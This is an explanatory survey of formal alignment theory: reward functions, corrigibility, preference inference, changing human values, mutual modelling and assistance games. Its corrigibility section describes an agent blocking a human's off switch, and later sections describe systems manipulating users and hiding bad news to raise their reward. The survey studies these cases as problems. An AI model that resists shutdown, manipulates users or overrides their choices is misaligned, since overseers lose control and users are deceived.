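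A safety limit can make an agent's preferences violate the independence axiom. Suppose A must maximize output, but its expected safety score may not fall below zero. Plan X has an output of 1 and a safety score of 0. Plan Y has an output of 3 and a score of −1, so it breaks the limit and A prefers X. Now suppose a fair coin flip decides whether the plan A chooses is replaced with plan Z, which has an output of 0 and a score of 1. Choosing Y now gives an expected output of 1.5 and an expected score of 0, while choosing X gives an expected output of 0.5. A now prefers Y, which violates the axiom because both plans have the same chance of being replaced with Z. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that a goal with such a constraint does not always reduce to a single reward.

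Aversion to risk can also make the best action depend on the past. In another of their examples, an agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If it dislikes variation enough, it chooses the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. It can do this only if it remembers the first reward or the state includes it.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives conditions under which a Markov reward can express goals with several objectives, goals that involve risk, and modal goals. A modal goal concerns what an agent could do, such as staying able to return to where it started. H's wish to remain able to switch A off is a modal goal. In a fixed environment, a modeller can mark the states where H still has that ability and reward A for being in them, but the marks may be wrong if the environment changes, for example if someone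 moves the switch.

People often make choices that violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Bowling and colleagues respond that a person can pursue a goal irrationally without the goal being irrational. This is reasonable, but it leaves open whether people's goals satisfy the axioms. A model that represents the human's goals with a Markov reward assumes that they do.

### Combining goals with different discount factors

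H often stands for more than one person, and people differ in how patient they are. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows that this alone can rule out a Markov reward, even if every individual goal has one. His example is a single agent with two objectives. Each day it either plays, for a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, or works, for a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The value of a plan is the sum of its values under the two objectives:

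| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But if the agent recalculates the values tomorrow, the best plan will again be to play for one day and then work. So the agent keeps putting off work and ends up with the worst plan in the table.

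Pitis proves that the problem is general. He requires the individual and combined preferences to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and to be consistent over time, so that an agent still wants tomorrow what it planned for tomorrow. He also requires the combined preference to rank two options equally whenever every individual does. A theorem of John Harsanyi then implies that the combined value is a weighted sum, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂, plus a constant. Looking one step ahead, the first person's future value has weight w₁γ₁ in this sum, because that person discounts it by γ₁. It must also have weight w₁γ, because the combined goal has its own discount factor γ. So γ must equal γ₁ and, by the same reasoning, γ₂, which is impossible if the two people discount differently.

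Pitis solves this by multiplying each objective's weight by that objective's own discount factor after each step. After one day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Working forever is then worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, and playing for one more day before working is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned. The weights depend on how much time has passed, but the reward is Markov again if the state includes one extra number for each objective.

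This solution favours patient people. After ten steps, the weight of work relative to play has grown by a factor of (0.9/0.5)¹⁰, or about 357. The solution also commits everyone to the preferences from the first step, which Pitis considers a poor way to treat later generations. He proposes gradually replacing old weights with current ones, which sacrifices some consistency. Using a single R_H(s) avoids these questions by assuming that everyone H represents discounts at the same rate, or that someone has already settled how to combine their preferences.

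### When every behaviour fits some goal

Extra variables in the state solved the problems with promises and with combined goals. But if a modeller keeps adding variables until the state contains the full history, every behaviour is optimal for some reward function, even that of a robot that only twitches. For any policy that picks a definite action after each history, the modeller can assign a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes that action and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, following the policy is worth 10 and any other behaviour is worth less.

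In 2018, Rohin Shah argued against a common reading of coherence arguments. In a typical coherence argument, an agent prefers room 1 to room 2, room 2 to room 3, and room 3 to room 1, and pays a penny for each move to a room it prefers, so it goes round in circles and loses money. An agent that avoids all such losses must act as if it maximized a utility function, and some people concluded that advanced AI systems will pursue goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs Shah's reply as saying that any behaviour maximizes some utility function but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximizing a utility function doesn't show that a system is goal-directed. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise points out that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, since an agent could value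 that exact history above all others.

If the agent can stay in any of the three rooms without penalty, no R(s) makes circling the only optimal behaviour. Staying in the room with the highest reward is always at least as good, and circling matches it only when all three rooms have the same reward. R(s, a) can make circling uniquely optimal by giving a reward of 1 for each move to the next room. The same method works for any policy that maps states to actions, so assuming that an agent maximises reward rules out very little once rewards can depend on actions.

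*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) argues against Shah's conclusion, claiming that there is pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, though not a logical guarantee of it. The *Comment* accepts Shah's argument as sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Neither reply restores the original inference, because a claim about pressure depends on facts about how AI systems develop.

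Another response is to require that the reward function be simpler than the behaviour it explains. A short R(s) that predicts what an agent will do in many situations meets this requirement, but a reward function that merely copies a policy does not, for the same reason that attributing a goal to a thermostat adds nothing. A model's prediction that A will seek resources or resist being moved therefore depends on the modeller's choice to reward only coarse states. If the model allowed unrestricted rewards over histories, any behaviour by A could be optimal.

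### Preferences over future states and accepting correction

The choice also affects whether A would accept correction. *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (Byrnes, 2021) distinguishes preferences over future states of the world from all other preferences, and argues that an agent with only the first kind will tend not to be corrigible (willing to let people correct it or shut it down).

Suppose A cares only whether the box is in the right-hand room at step 10. At step 5, H decides that the box should go left and reaches for A's off switch. If A lets H press it, the box ends up on the left and A gets 0. If A blocks H, the box ends up on the right and A gets 1. Nothing in A's goal counts against blocking H, because the goal depends only on where the box is at step 10. Adding "H is in control at step 10" to the goal doesn't solve the problem, because A could override H at step 5 and hand back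 control at step 9.

Byrnes's remedy is to also give A preferences of another kind, such as a preference that people remain in control throughout. One reply in the online discussion of *consequentialism and corrigibility* is that earlier research already allowed for such preferences. One formal paper on corrigibility defines utility over a first action, an observation and a second action, which are the whole history of its three-step scenario. Another assigns rewards to histories, and a third gives a reward at every step. On this view, preferences over future states alone may be a simplification from thought experiments. Byrnes conceded that he had not read one of these papers, but held that some prominent researchers expect powerful AI systems to care purely about long-term results.

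The strength of the argument also depends on what the state contains. If the state at step 10 includes an accurate record of whether A blocked H at step 5, then R(s) can penalize blocking. The conflict arises when the state leaves out such facts, or when A's goal gives them no weight. Preferences over histories alone do not make A corrigible, since A could value a history in which it is never interrupted.

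Other proposals change the goal more radically. Wilbin describes an interview with Max Harms, who wants to train AI systems to have deference to human control as their only goal. Harms argues that any additional goal, even "make the world good", can give a system a reason to resist shutdown. The philosopher Goldstein suggests an agent that tries to satisfy both its present utility function and the ones it may have later, so that a change of goal is not simply a loss for the agent.

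All of these proposals require someone to define control or deference. "H is in control" is easy to write as a variable in a small model, but for a real system someone would have to work out which physical situations count as human control.

### Goals about things in a person's picture of the world

Writing H's reward as R_H(s) assumes that H's values are a function of the environment's actual state. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that a person's values are instead functions of variables in that person's own model of the world. The person never directly observes some of these variables.

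In Wentworth's example, an AI system tries to find out what someone wants by asking them to rank pictures of possible worlds. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place in a distant country. The person probably won't notice it in the pictures and will rank that world about the same as one without the genocide, although they would much prefer the latter. If the system treated the rankings as the person's true preferences, it would learn to value worlds that look good to the person. The summary *the pointers problem distilled* adds that people care about things they cannot observe, such as how happy someone else feels.

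H's reward is R_H(m), where m describes the world in H's terms. To turn this into R_H(s), the modeller needs a rule that assigns an m to each s. The rule could use what H would believe in state s, but then A can raise the reward by hiding bad news. It could instead use what H's concepts refer to, which avoids this incentive, but what they refer to may be unclear. For example, if H wants to keep an ancestor's spirit content and A's model of the world contains no spirits, s has no obvious feature to reward. Even "promise outstanding" has this problem. People know what it means, but A would have to infer it from what was said and what both sides understood by it.

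Van Roy describes a similar difficulty for systems that learn rewards from human choices. An AI system uses some rule to update its state from what it observes. The person may use a different rule to follow the same events, and attach rewards to the states in their own head. The system then has to learn both what the person's states are and how much the person values each one. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, a follow-up to Wentworth's essay, warns that several related problems go by the same name. Getting an AI system to have a concept that matches the human one is a different problem from making that concept the target of the system's goal.

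### When an agent's picture of the world changes

An agent's goal may lose its definite meaning if the agent replaces its model of the world. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, that goal may no longer be well defined.

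Defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs would avoid the problem, because these stay the same when the agent's model changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the outside world, and an agent rewarded for its inputs might manipulate those inputs.

He proposes translating the goal instead. The agent uses a map φ that assigns to each state in the new model a probability distribution over states in the old one, and a second map in the other direction. It chooses the two maps so that each model reproduces, as closely as possible, the other's predictions about the effects of actions and what the agent will observe. The value of a new state is then the expected value of the old states under the distribution that φ assigns to it.

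De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. In the best of ten runs, φ matched the two ends with the old ends, the second cell with the old second and the fourth with the old third. It matched the middle cell about equally with the old second and third. The right end kept its value of 1 and all other cells had value 0, as one would hope.

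The result is less clear for a goal in the middle of the corridor. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four cells, the same map would give the new fourth cell a value of 1 and the new third cell a value of about 0.5. This would satisfy a designer who had meant "next to the right end" but not one who had meant "two steps from the left end". Both descriptions pick out the same cell in the old corridor, so the original utility function doesn't indicate which one the designer meant.

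De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and available actions stay the same.

H and A could also have different models at the same time. If H thinks the corridor has four cells and asks A to stand in the third, but A knows there are five, A has to make the same translation. Two-agent models usually avoid this problem by defining R_H and R_A on one shared set of states.

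## How each agent is assumed to model the other

At the junction, H's best policy depended on its model of A. A also needs a model of H, both to plan around H's actions and to work out what H wants. Most formal models use one function for both purposes. This function, called a behavioural model, takes H's reward function and returns H's policy. A applies it forwards to predict H's actions and backwards to infer H's reward function from observed actions.

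### Rules for predicting H

The common rules use Q-values. Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward H can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. At the junction, with γ = 0.9 and nobody else there, Q is 9 for going left and 14.6 for going right.

If A models H as perfectly rational, it assumes that H always takes an action with the highest Q-value. If H then goes left once because it is distracted, A has to conclude that H values the left route at least as much as the right. Nothing H does later can correct this, because A has already given the true reward function a probability of zero.

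A Boltzmann-rational H makes mistakes, but makes costly ones less often. The probability of each action is proportional to exp(βQ), where β measures how reliably H picks the better action. With two actions worth 1 and 0, H takes the better one with probability

exp(β) / (exp(β) + 1)

This is 50% at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3. As β grows, H approaches perfect rationality. The rule is also a common way to represent human error in the off-switch game.

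*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes another common rule, maximal causal entropy, under which H maximizes its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. An H that follows this rule accounts for its own future randomness when it plans, whereas a Boltzmann-rational H also chooses noisily but plans as if its later choices will be perfect.

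Both noisy rules treat mistakes as random, but people often make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose H wants to stop smoking but lights a cigarette every evening. A assumes that β is 3 and that H values one of the two options, smoking or abstaining, by 1 more than the other. It starts with even odds on which one H prefers. Each cigarette then multiplies the odds that H prefers smoking by e³, or about 20. After three evenings, A puts the odds that H wants to smoke at more than 8,000 to 1.

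A modeller can instead specify H's policy for each possible goal directly, without assuming that H is close to optimal. Suppose someone who wants tea turns left 90% of the time, and someone who wants coffee does so 30% of the time, perhaps out of habit. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, seeing H turn left raises the probability of tea to 75%. This approach can represent any systematic error, but the modeller needs a source for the percentages. They could train H for each goal in a world without A, but this leaves out how H would react to A.

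### The same behaviour fits opposite goals

A might try to learn both H's reward function and how H pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* why behaviour alone cannot determine both. They describe H as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and the planner p can be any function from reward functions to policies. A pair is compatible with H's behaviour if p(R) is the policy H follows. A already knows that policy in full, so watching H for longer would not help.

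If H goes right at the junction, at least three pairs are compatible with its choice:

| Planner | Reward per step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest value | 2 in the right room, 1 in the left | H goes right |
| Picks the lowest value | −2 in the right room, −1 in the left | H goes right |
| Goes right whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | H goes right |

Under the first explanation, H gets what it wants. Under the second, it consistently acts against its own goals, and under the third, it acts on reflex and has no goal. If A accepted the second explanation and tried to help, it would send H left, which is the worse route under the first explanation.

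Every reward function is compatible with every policy, because some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with a theorem by Everitt and colleagues about regret, the gap between the best achievable value and the value obtained. Whatever policy A adopts, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. Without assumptions about the planner, A cannot rule out that this reward function is H's.

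### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument has four steps:

1. Any compatible pair yields H's policy once a program applies the planner to the reward function, which takes only a short extra instruction. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
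2. A short program can turn the policy into a reflex with no goal. The same is true of a planner that maximizes immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for whatever H does. These pairs are therefore close to the lowest possible complexity.
3. Reversing both the planner and the reward function takes only a few more symbols. If (p, R) is the true pair, a planner that minimizes, paired with −R, is about equally simple.
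4. A pair that people would find reasonable contains extra information about H's biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to specify how much of each such choice is bias and how much is preference.

The first three steps are proved, given a programming language in which the basic operations are short. This condition is needed because someone could invent a language in which the right pair has the shortest possible name. The fourth step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between people in the same culture, and even within one person.

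The third step alone shows that simplicity cannot distinguish R from its opposite. The fourth leads to the stronger conclusion that simplicity favours the wrong answer. If each extra bit of program length halves a pair's initial probability, a reasonable pair that is 50 bits longer than the reflex starts out about 10¹⁵ times less likely.

Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. If running time counts as well as length, the reflex is still among the simplest pairs. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails because all the complexity can go into the other part. Requiring the two to be about equally complex also fails, because H could then be modelled as a reflex in half of the states and a maximizer of an artificial reward in the other half.

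### Adding assumptions about H

People routinely infer each other's goals and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions concern which goals are plausible and what counts as reasonable behaviour. "H is roughly rational" is one, and "H does not want to be ruined" could be another.

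Knowledge of how H reaches its decisions could provide further assumptions. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She holds a strong hand, but Bob is playing very confidently. She may want his money and call because her cards will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and call because his confidence suggests that he has the better hand. If Alice were a program, an observer could tell which goal she had by reading the code to see whether she calls when she estimates from the cards that she will win, or when she estimates from Bob's behaviour that she will lose. This would work only if a variable labelled "probability of winning" really represented that probability. With a human Alice, someone would have to find the corresponding variables in her brain, which is a version of the pointers problem.

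If the modeller fixes the planner, more observation becomes useful. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, study agents that may care about each other. With two agents, each maximizes its own intrinsic reward plus λ times the other's, where λ is positive for an altruist, zero for a selfish agent and negative for a spiteful one. This makes inference harder, because H may be acting for someone else's sake. They assume a quantal response equilibrium, which extends the Boltzmann rule to several agents. Each agent's action probabilities are proportional to exp(βQ), with Q averaged over what the others do. They prove that observing each agent in two sufficiently different groups can determine its intrinsic reward up to a constant, because changing the other agents changes the environment it faces.

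Their proof treats this equilibrium as unique for given rewards, but it isn't always. The junction game with β = 1 has three such equilibria. In one, each agent goes right about 41% of the time. In the other two, one agent almost always goes right and the other almost never does. An observer who does not know which equilibrium the agents are in could mistake a difference in equilibrium for a difference in goals.

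### What a slightly wrong model of H costs

Any usable assumption about H will be partly wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says the standard models of H are known to be inaccurate in most applications. The practical question is whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the inferred goal.

Skalse and Abate assume that H chooses its policy by one rule, while A infers H's reward function as if H used another. They measure the distance between H's true reward function and the inferred one. The distance is 0 if both rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. A small distance also limits how much H can lose if A maximizes the inferred reward function instead of the true one.

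The perfectly rational model does not guarantee a small error even when it is correct, because many different reward functions have the same optimal policy. The Boltzmann model does better in one respect, because A can assume the wrong β and still rank all policies correctly. Doubling all rewards and halving β leaves H's behaviour unchanged, so a wrong β only makes A misjudge the scale of the rewards.

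A wrong discount factor is much more serious. Skalse and Abate prove that even the smallest error in γ can make the inferred reward function essentially unrelated to the true one. At the junction, for example, suppose H's discount factor is 0.9 but A assumes 0.91. Any reward function that explains H's choices under A's assumption can be changed by adding a bonus of 910 for entering the left room and a penalty of 90 for every later step there. With γ = 0.91, the penalties are worth −910 on entry and cancel the bonus, so the new reward function predicts the same behaviour as the old one and A cannot rule it out. With the true γ of 0.9, the penalties are worth only −810, so going left has an extra value of 100, although H prefers going right by 5.6.

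Errors about the environment have the same effect. Suppose A thinks H wins a bet 50% of the time, when H really wins 51%. Adding 1,000 to a reward function for winning and subtracting 1,000 for losing would not change A's predictions, but at the true odds it would make each bet worth 20 more.

Small errors in the observed policy can also matter. If H values two actions at 0.01 and 0 and β is 1, it picks the first 50.25% of the time, compared with 49.75% if its preference were reversed. A would need more than 100,000 observations to distinguish the two preferences reliably. Skalse and Abate show that requiring reward functions to have a minimum size does not remove the problem, because a reward function can contain large numbers that cancel out, as in the discounting example, and still give H only a weak reason to choose one action over another.

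These are worst-case results, so a single badly matched pair of reward functions is enough to break the guarantee. A designer can exclude some of these pairs by restricting the possible goals. For example, if reward depends only on the current state, entering the left room cannot earn a different amount from staying there, which rules out the discounting example. But the restriction helps only if H's true reward function satisfies it. Experimental evidence is more encouraging. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a study by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of H caused large errors, but better models reduced them.

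Even a correct model of H has limits. Skalse and Abate show that a reward function learned in one environment may lead to bad behaviour in another with different transitions or a different discount factor. Their analysis covers only a single agent and leaves the multi-agent case open. The result is still a reason for caution in two-agent models, because if A learns H's goal by watching H act alone, A changes the environment when it starts to act.

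### When H's goal changes

All of these methods infer a single, fixed reward function. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the reward function is fixed. In its model, H has a cognitive state θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each θ has its own reward function R_θ. The transition function determines both the next θ and the next state of the environment, so A's actions can change what H wants.

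In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a user named Bob. Bob dislikes them at first, so showing them earns −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later showing earns 100. If doing nothing earns 0, showing them three times earns 100 in total. A system that maximizes Bob's reward as he judges it at each moment will therefore convert him whenever it plans three or more steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over time have a similar objective.

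Adding θ to the state would make the reward Markov again, as the "promise outstanding" variable did for promises, but it would not settle which version of Bob should judge the outcome. The mathematics also does not distinguish manipulation from education, because the same numbers could describe a student who comes to love a subject they disliked.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each of which answers this question differently:

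| Objective | Who judges A's actions | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | H at each moment | A gains by making H easier to please |
| Final reward | H at the end | Influence can be worthwhile even in a single step |
| Initial reward | H at the start | A may entrench H's first views |
| Natural shifts reward | H as H would have become without A | A does not help H's values improve beyond that |
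| Constrained real-time reward | H at each moment, if A leaves H's development unchanged | Often little is allowed except inaction |
| Myopic reward | H now, one step at a time | A may choose clickbait and plans less well |
| Privileged reward | A version of H chosen by the designer | The designer has to justify the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every possible version of H, none of which may prefer inaction | Sometimes only inaction qualifies |

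An assistant that evaluates every outcome by H's initial reward function can still have a reason to influence H. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to become a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that maximizes Derek's initial reward pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though each step as a poet earns −10 under his new reward function.

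Having the system plan fewer steps ahead does not work in every case either. It would protect Bob, because the system benefits from converting him only after three steps. But clickbait benefits the system more at first and loses the user's trust later, so only a system that plans further ahead has a reason to avoid it.

Armstrong and Mindermann reach a related result with their planners. Suppose A can override H's behaviour, for example through manipulative advertising, so that H acts as if it had a new goal. H's behaviour afterwards fits two explanations, one in which H wants the new thing and another in which A has forced H to act against an unchanged goal. Say A puts a probability of only 1% on the first. H's original goal is worth 10 without interference and 9.5 with it, and the new goal would be worth 100. The expected value of overriding H is then

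0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5 ≈ 10.4

This exceeds 10, so A overrides H. If H is irrational, A has a further reason to do so, because A can get more of what H really wants by taking over H's decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their formalism has no concept of self-determination that would count against this.

### Whether preferences are the right target

These problems are partly why some researchers reject preferences as the target of alignment. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticizes what it calls the preferentist approach, which assumes that preferences represent human values adequately, that rationality means satisfying them as well as possible, and that AI systems should therefore serve them.

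One objection to using any R_H is that people's values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. Suppose H cannot rank a career in music against one in law. If H valued the two equally, an extra $100 a year for the lawyer would make H prefer law. For many people it would not, so the careers are neither equal nor ranked, and assigning each a single number cannot represent H's attitude. This violates the completeness axiom, which any R_H requires.

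Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, makes a similar argument, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. An AI system could keep a list of the options that no other option beats on every value, but it still has to pick one when it acts. Spizzirri also objects to the reply that a modeller can assume a utility function and estimate the rest from data, because that assumption is already a claim about what human values are like. This agrees with Armstrong and Mindermann's result that some normative assumption is unavoidable. Designers therefore have to defend their assumptions, but some of them could still be true. Spizzirri's stronger claim, that Berlin's argument refutes utility functions as a description of human values, depends on a disputed philosophical position.

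Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI systems with normative standards for their social roles, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and having the people affected negotiate those standards. In a two-agent model, A's objective would then no longer be R_H. A good assistant might refuse to convert Bob even if every later Bob would be grateful. But A would still have to learn or receive the standards, and behaviour underdetermines standards as much as it does preferences. An assistant's record of refusals, for instance, could reflect a rule, a habit or a fear of punishment.

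### Two agents that model each other

So far A has modelled H, but H also has expectations about A. If each agent at the junction expects the other to move at random, both go left. If each expects the other to reason this way, both go right and block each other. If they reason one step further, both go left again. At every level, each agent underestimates by one step how far the other reasons.

Agents could instead learn about each other from experience. Each agent assigns probabilities to hypotheses about the other's policy, updates the probabilities after every move and plays the best response. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that in repeated games such agents eventually play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium if each gives some probability to the other's true policy from the start, a condition called a grain of truth.

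When both agents learn, it is hard to ensure that each agent's hypotheses include the other's actual policy. Suppose each of A's hypotheses is that H goes right with some fixed probability. If H is the same kind of learner, its probability of going right changes as it learns about A, so all of A's hypotheses are false. A could add such learners to its hypotheses, but A would then be a more complex kind of learner, which H's hypotheses do not include. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of policies that includes the best responses of agents who use that same set as their hypotheses.

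The set of all computer programs does not contain the best response to a mixture of those programs, because some of them run forever without producing a move and no program can identify all the ones that do. Self-reference causes a further difficulty, because if H could run a perfect predictor of its own next move and do the opposite, every definite prediction would be wrong.

Reflective oracles solve this by randomizing. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions such as "does this program output 1 with a probability above one half?", even about programs that consult the oracle themselves. It must answer correctly unless the probability is exactly one half, in which case it may answer at random. Suppose H asks this question about itself, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes half the time, H outputs 1 exactly half the time,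 so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) used reflective oracles to construct a suitable set of policies. It contains every computable policy and the best responses to a broad range of beliefs over the set. An agent that always plays its best response may still explore too little to learn to act well in an unknown environment. Thompson sampling avoids this by having the agent repeatedly pick a hypothesis at random, according to its current probability, and act on it for a while. Agents that do this converge to approximate Nash equilibria in any computable environment. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) extended these results and showed that agents that play best responses also converge in known repeated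 games.

No program can implement a reflective oracle exactly, but a program can approach one through successive guesses, without ever knowing when a guess is final. The results therefore show that two agents can consistently model each other, not that real systems do so. A human H, for example, does not update a probability distribution over all computable policies. The results also do not solve the problem of multiple equilibria, since two agents may understand each other perfectly in an equilibrium that favours A.

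### Agents as part of the environment

Even models that use reflective oracles usually place the agent outside its environment. The agent receives observations and sends back actions, but its reasoning is not part of the environment. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant compare this to someone playing a video game. The comparison does not fit a robot that has to reason about a world containing itself.

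The separation leaves out several things that matter for alignment. An embedded agent is smaller than the world and cannot hold a complete model of it. Other agents can read its code, copy it or change it, and it may be able to change itself. In an ordinary Markov game, "H retrains A" is not a possible action, because A's policy is not part of the state. A modeller can add an off switch as a state variable, but to study an A that resists retraining, they would have to represent A's policy or reward function inside the environment.

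Choice also becomes harder to define. Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10 and knows its own program well enough to prove that it will take the $5. The statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is then true in ordinary logic, because its first half is false. An agent that searches for proofs about its options could prove this statement first and take the $5 because of it. An agent outside its environment avoids the problem, since it can treat its action as a free variable.

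*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans et al., 2025) develops a theory of agents that predict their own actions along with their observations. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. In a prisoner's dilemma, suppose each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner 0. If H's choice is independent of A's, A always does better by defecting. Now suppose A believes with probability q that H will make the same choice as A. The expected payoff is 3q for cooperating and q + 5(1 − q) for defecting, so A cooperates if q is above 5/7, or about 0.71.

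This kind of cooperation is most plausible between copies of the same program. A human reasons very differently from an AI system, so A may have little reason to expect its choice to match H's. Decision theorists also disagree about whether an agent should treat its own choice as evidence about another agent's choice when it cannot affect that choice.

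## Assistance games: one goal, known only to the human

So far, A has had to infer H's goal from actions that H chose for other reasons. In an assistance game, H also has a reason to make its goal clear, because both agents receive H's reward and only H knows what earns it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this game cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

### How the game works

The game has eight parts:

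(S, X_H, X_A, T, Θ, R, P₀, γ)

The states S, the action sets X_H and X_A, the transition function T and the discount factor γ are the same as in any Markov game. Θ is the set of goals that H might have, and θ is the one it does have. R(s, a_H, a_A; θ) is the reward for a state and a pair of actions, given that goal. P₀ is the prior, which gives the probability of each starting state and goal, and both agents know it. Play goes as follows:

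1. Chance picks a starting state and a goal θ according to P₀. H sees θ, but A does not.
2. Both agents see the state and choose their actions.
3. Both receive the same reward, and each sees what the other did.
4. The transition function determines the next state, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with the same θ.

A's policy can depend on all past states and actions, but not on past rewards, which could give θ away.

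*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) explains that H has an incentive to act informatively because this makes A more helpful. The game needs no separate reward for H to teach or for A to learn.

### Turning two agents into one

When two agents share a reward but each has private information, finding their best pair of policies is extremely hard in general. An assistance game is easier because θ is the only private fact. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this by replacing both agents with an imaginary coordinator:

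1. The coordinator sees the states and actions but not θ.
2. At each step, it gives A an action and gives H a rule that lists an action for every possible θ.
3. H looks up its actual θ in the rule and takes that action.
4. The coordinator sees the action and updates its probabilities for θ.

The coordinator is a single agent in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a Markov decision process whose state is partly hidden. With 100 states and 20 goals, the POMDP has 2,000 combinations of state and goal. The coordinator knows only what A knows, so at least one optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and A's beliefs about θ.

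With 20 goals and three actions for H, the coordinator still has 3²⁰ rules to choose from, or about 3.5 billion. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that exact methods take time exponential in the number of actions, so they work only for very small games.

The coordinator also gives H instructions, which assumes that a human can be programmed to follow them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that this is infeasible, but suggest that the solution could help train people to be better teachers.

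### Why the best demonstration is not the best lesson

In one of their examples, H and A make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to H and a staple is worth 1 − θ. A's prior over θ is uniform from 0 to 1. H goes first and makes two paperclips, one of each, or two staples. A sees the result, then makes 90 paperclips, 50 of each, or 90 staples, and the game ends.

If H ignored A, H would make two paperclips when θ is above 0.5 and two staples when θ is below 0.5. Making one of each is always worth 1, which equals the best alternative when θ is exactly 0.5 and is worse otherwise.

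The reward is linear in θ, so A needs to know only the average, m, of the values of θ that are still possible. A expects a reward of 90m from making paperclips, 50 from an even split and 90(1 − m) from making staples. It should make 90 paperclips if m is above 5/9, 90 staples if m is below 4/9, and 50 of each in between. If H ignores A and makes two paperclips, m is 0.75 and A makes 90 more paperclips. If H instead makes two staples, m is 0.25 and A makes 90 more staples. One of each would mean θ is 0.5, so A would make 50 of each.

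An H that expects these responses can compare the totals:

| H makes | A makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Two paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ |
| One of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| Two staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |

Making one of each gives the highest total when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.446 and 0.554). At θ = 0.49, for example, H's own output is worth 0.02 less if it makes one of each instead of two staples, but the total rises from 46.92 to 51.

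H's new policy changes what A can infer, so A has to compare its options again:

| A sees | Possible θ | Average | 90 paperclips | 50 of each | 90 staples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two paperclips | 0.554 to 1 | 0.777 | **69.9** | 50 | 20.1 |
| One of each | 0.446 to 0.554 | 0.5 | 45 | **50** | 45 |
| Two staples | 0 to 0.446 | 0.223 | 20.1 | 50 | **69.9** |

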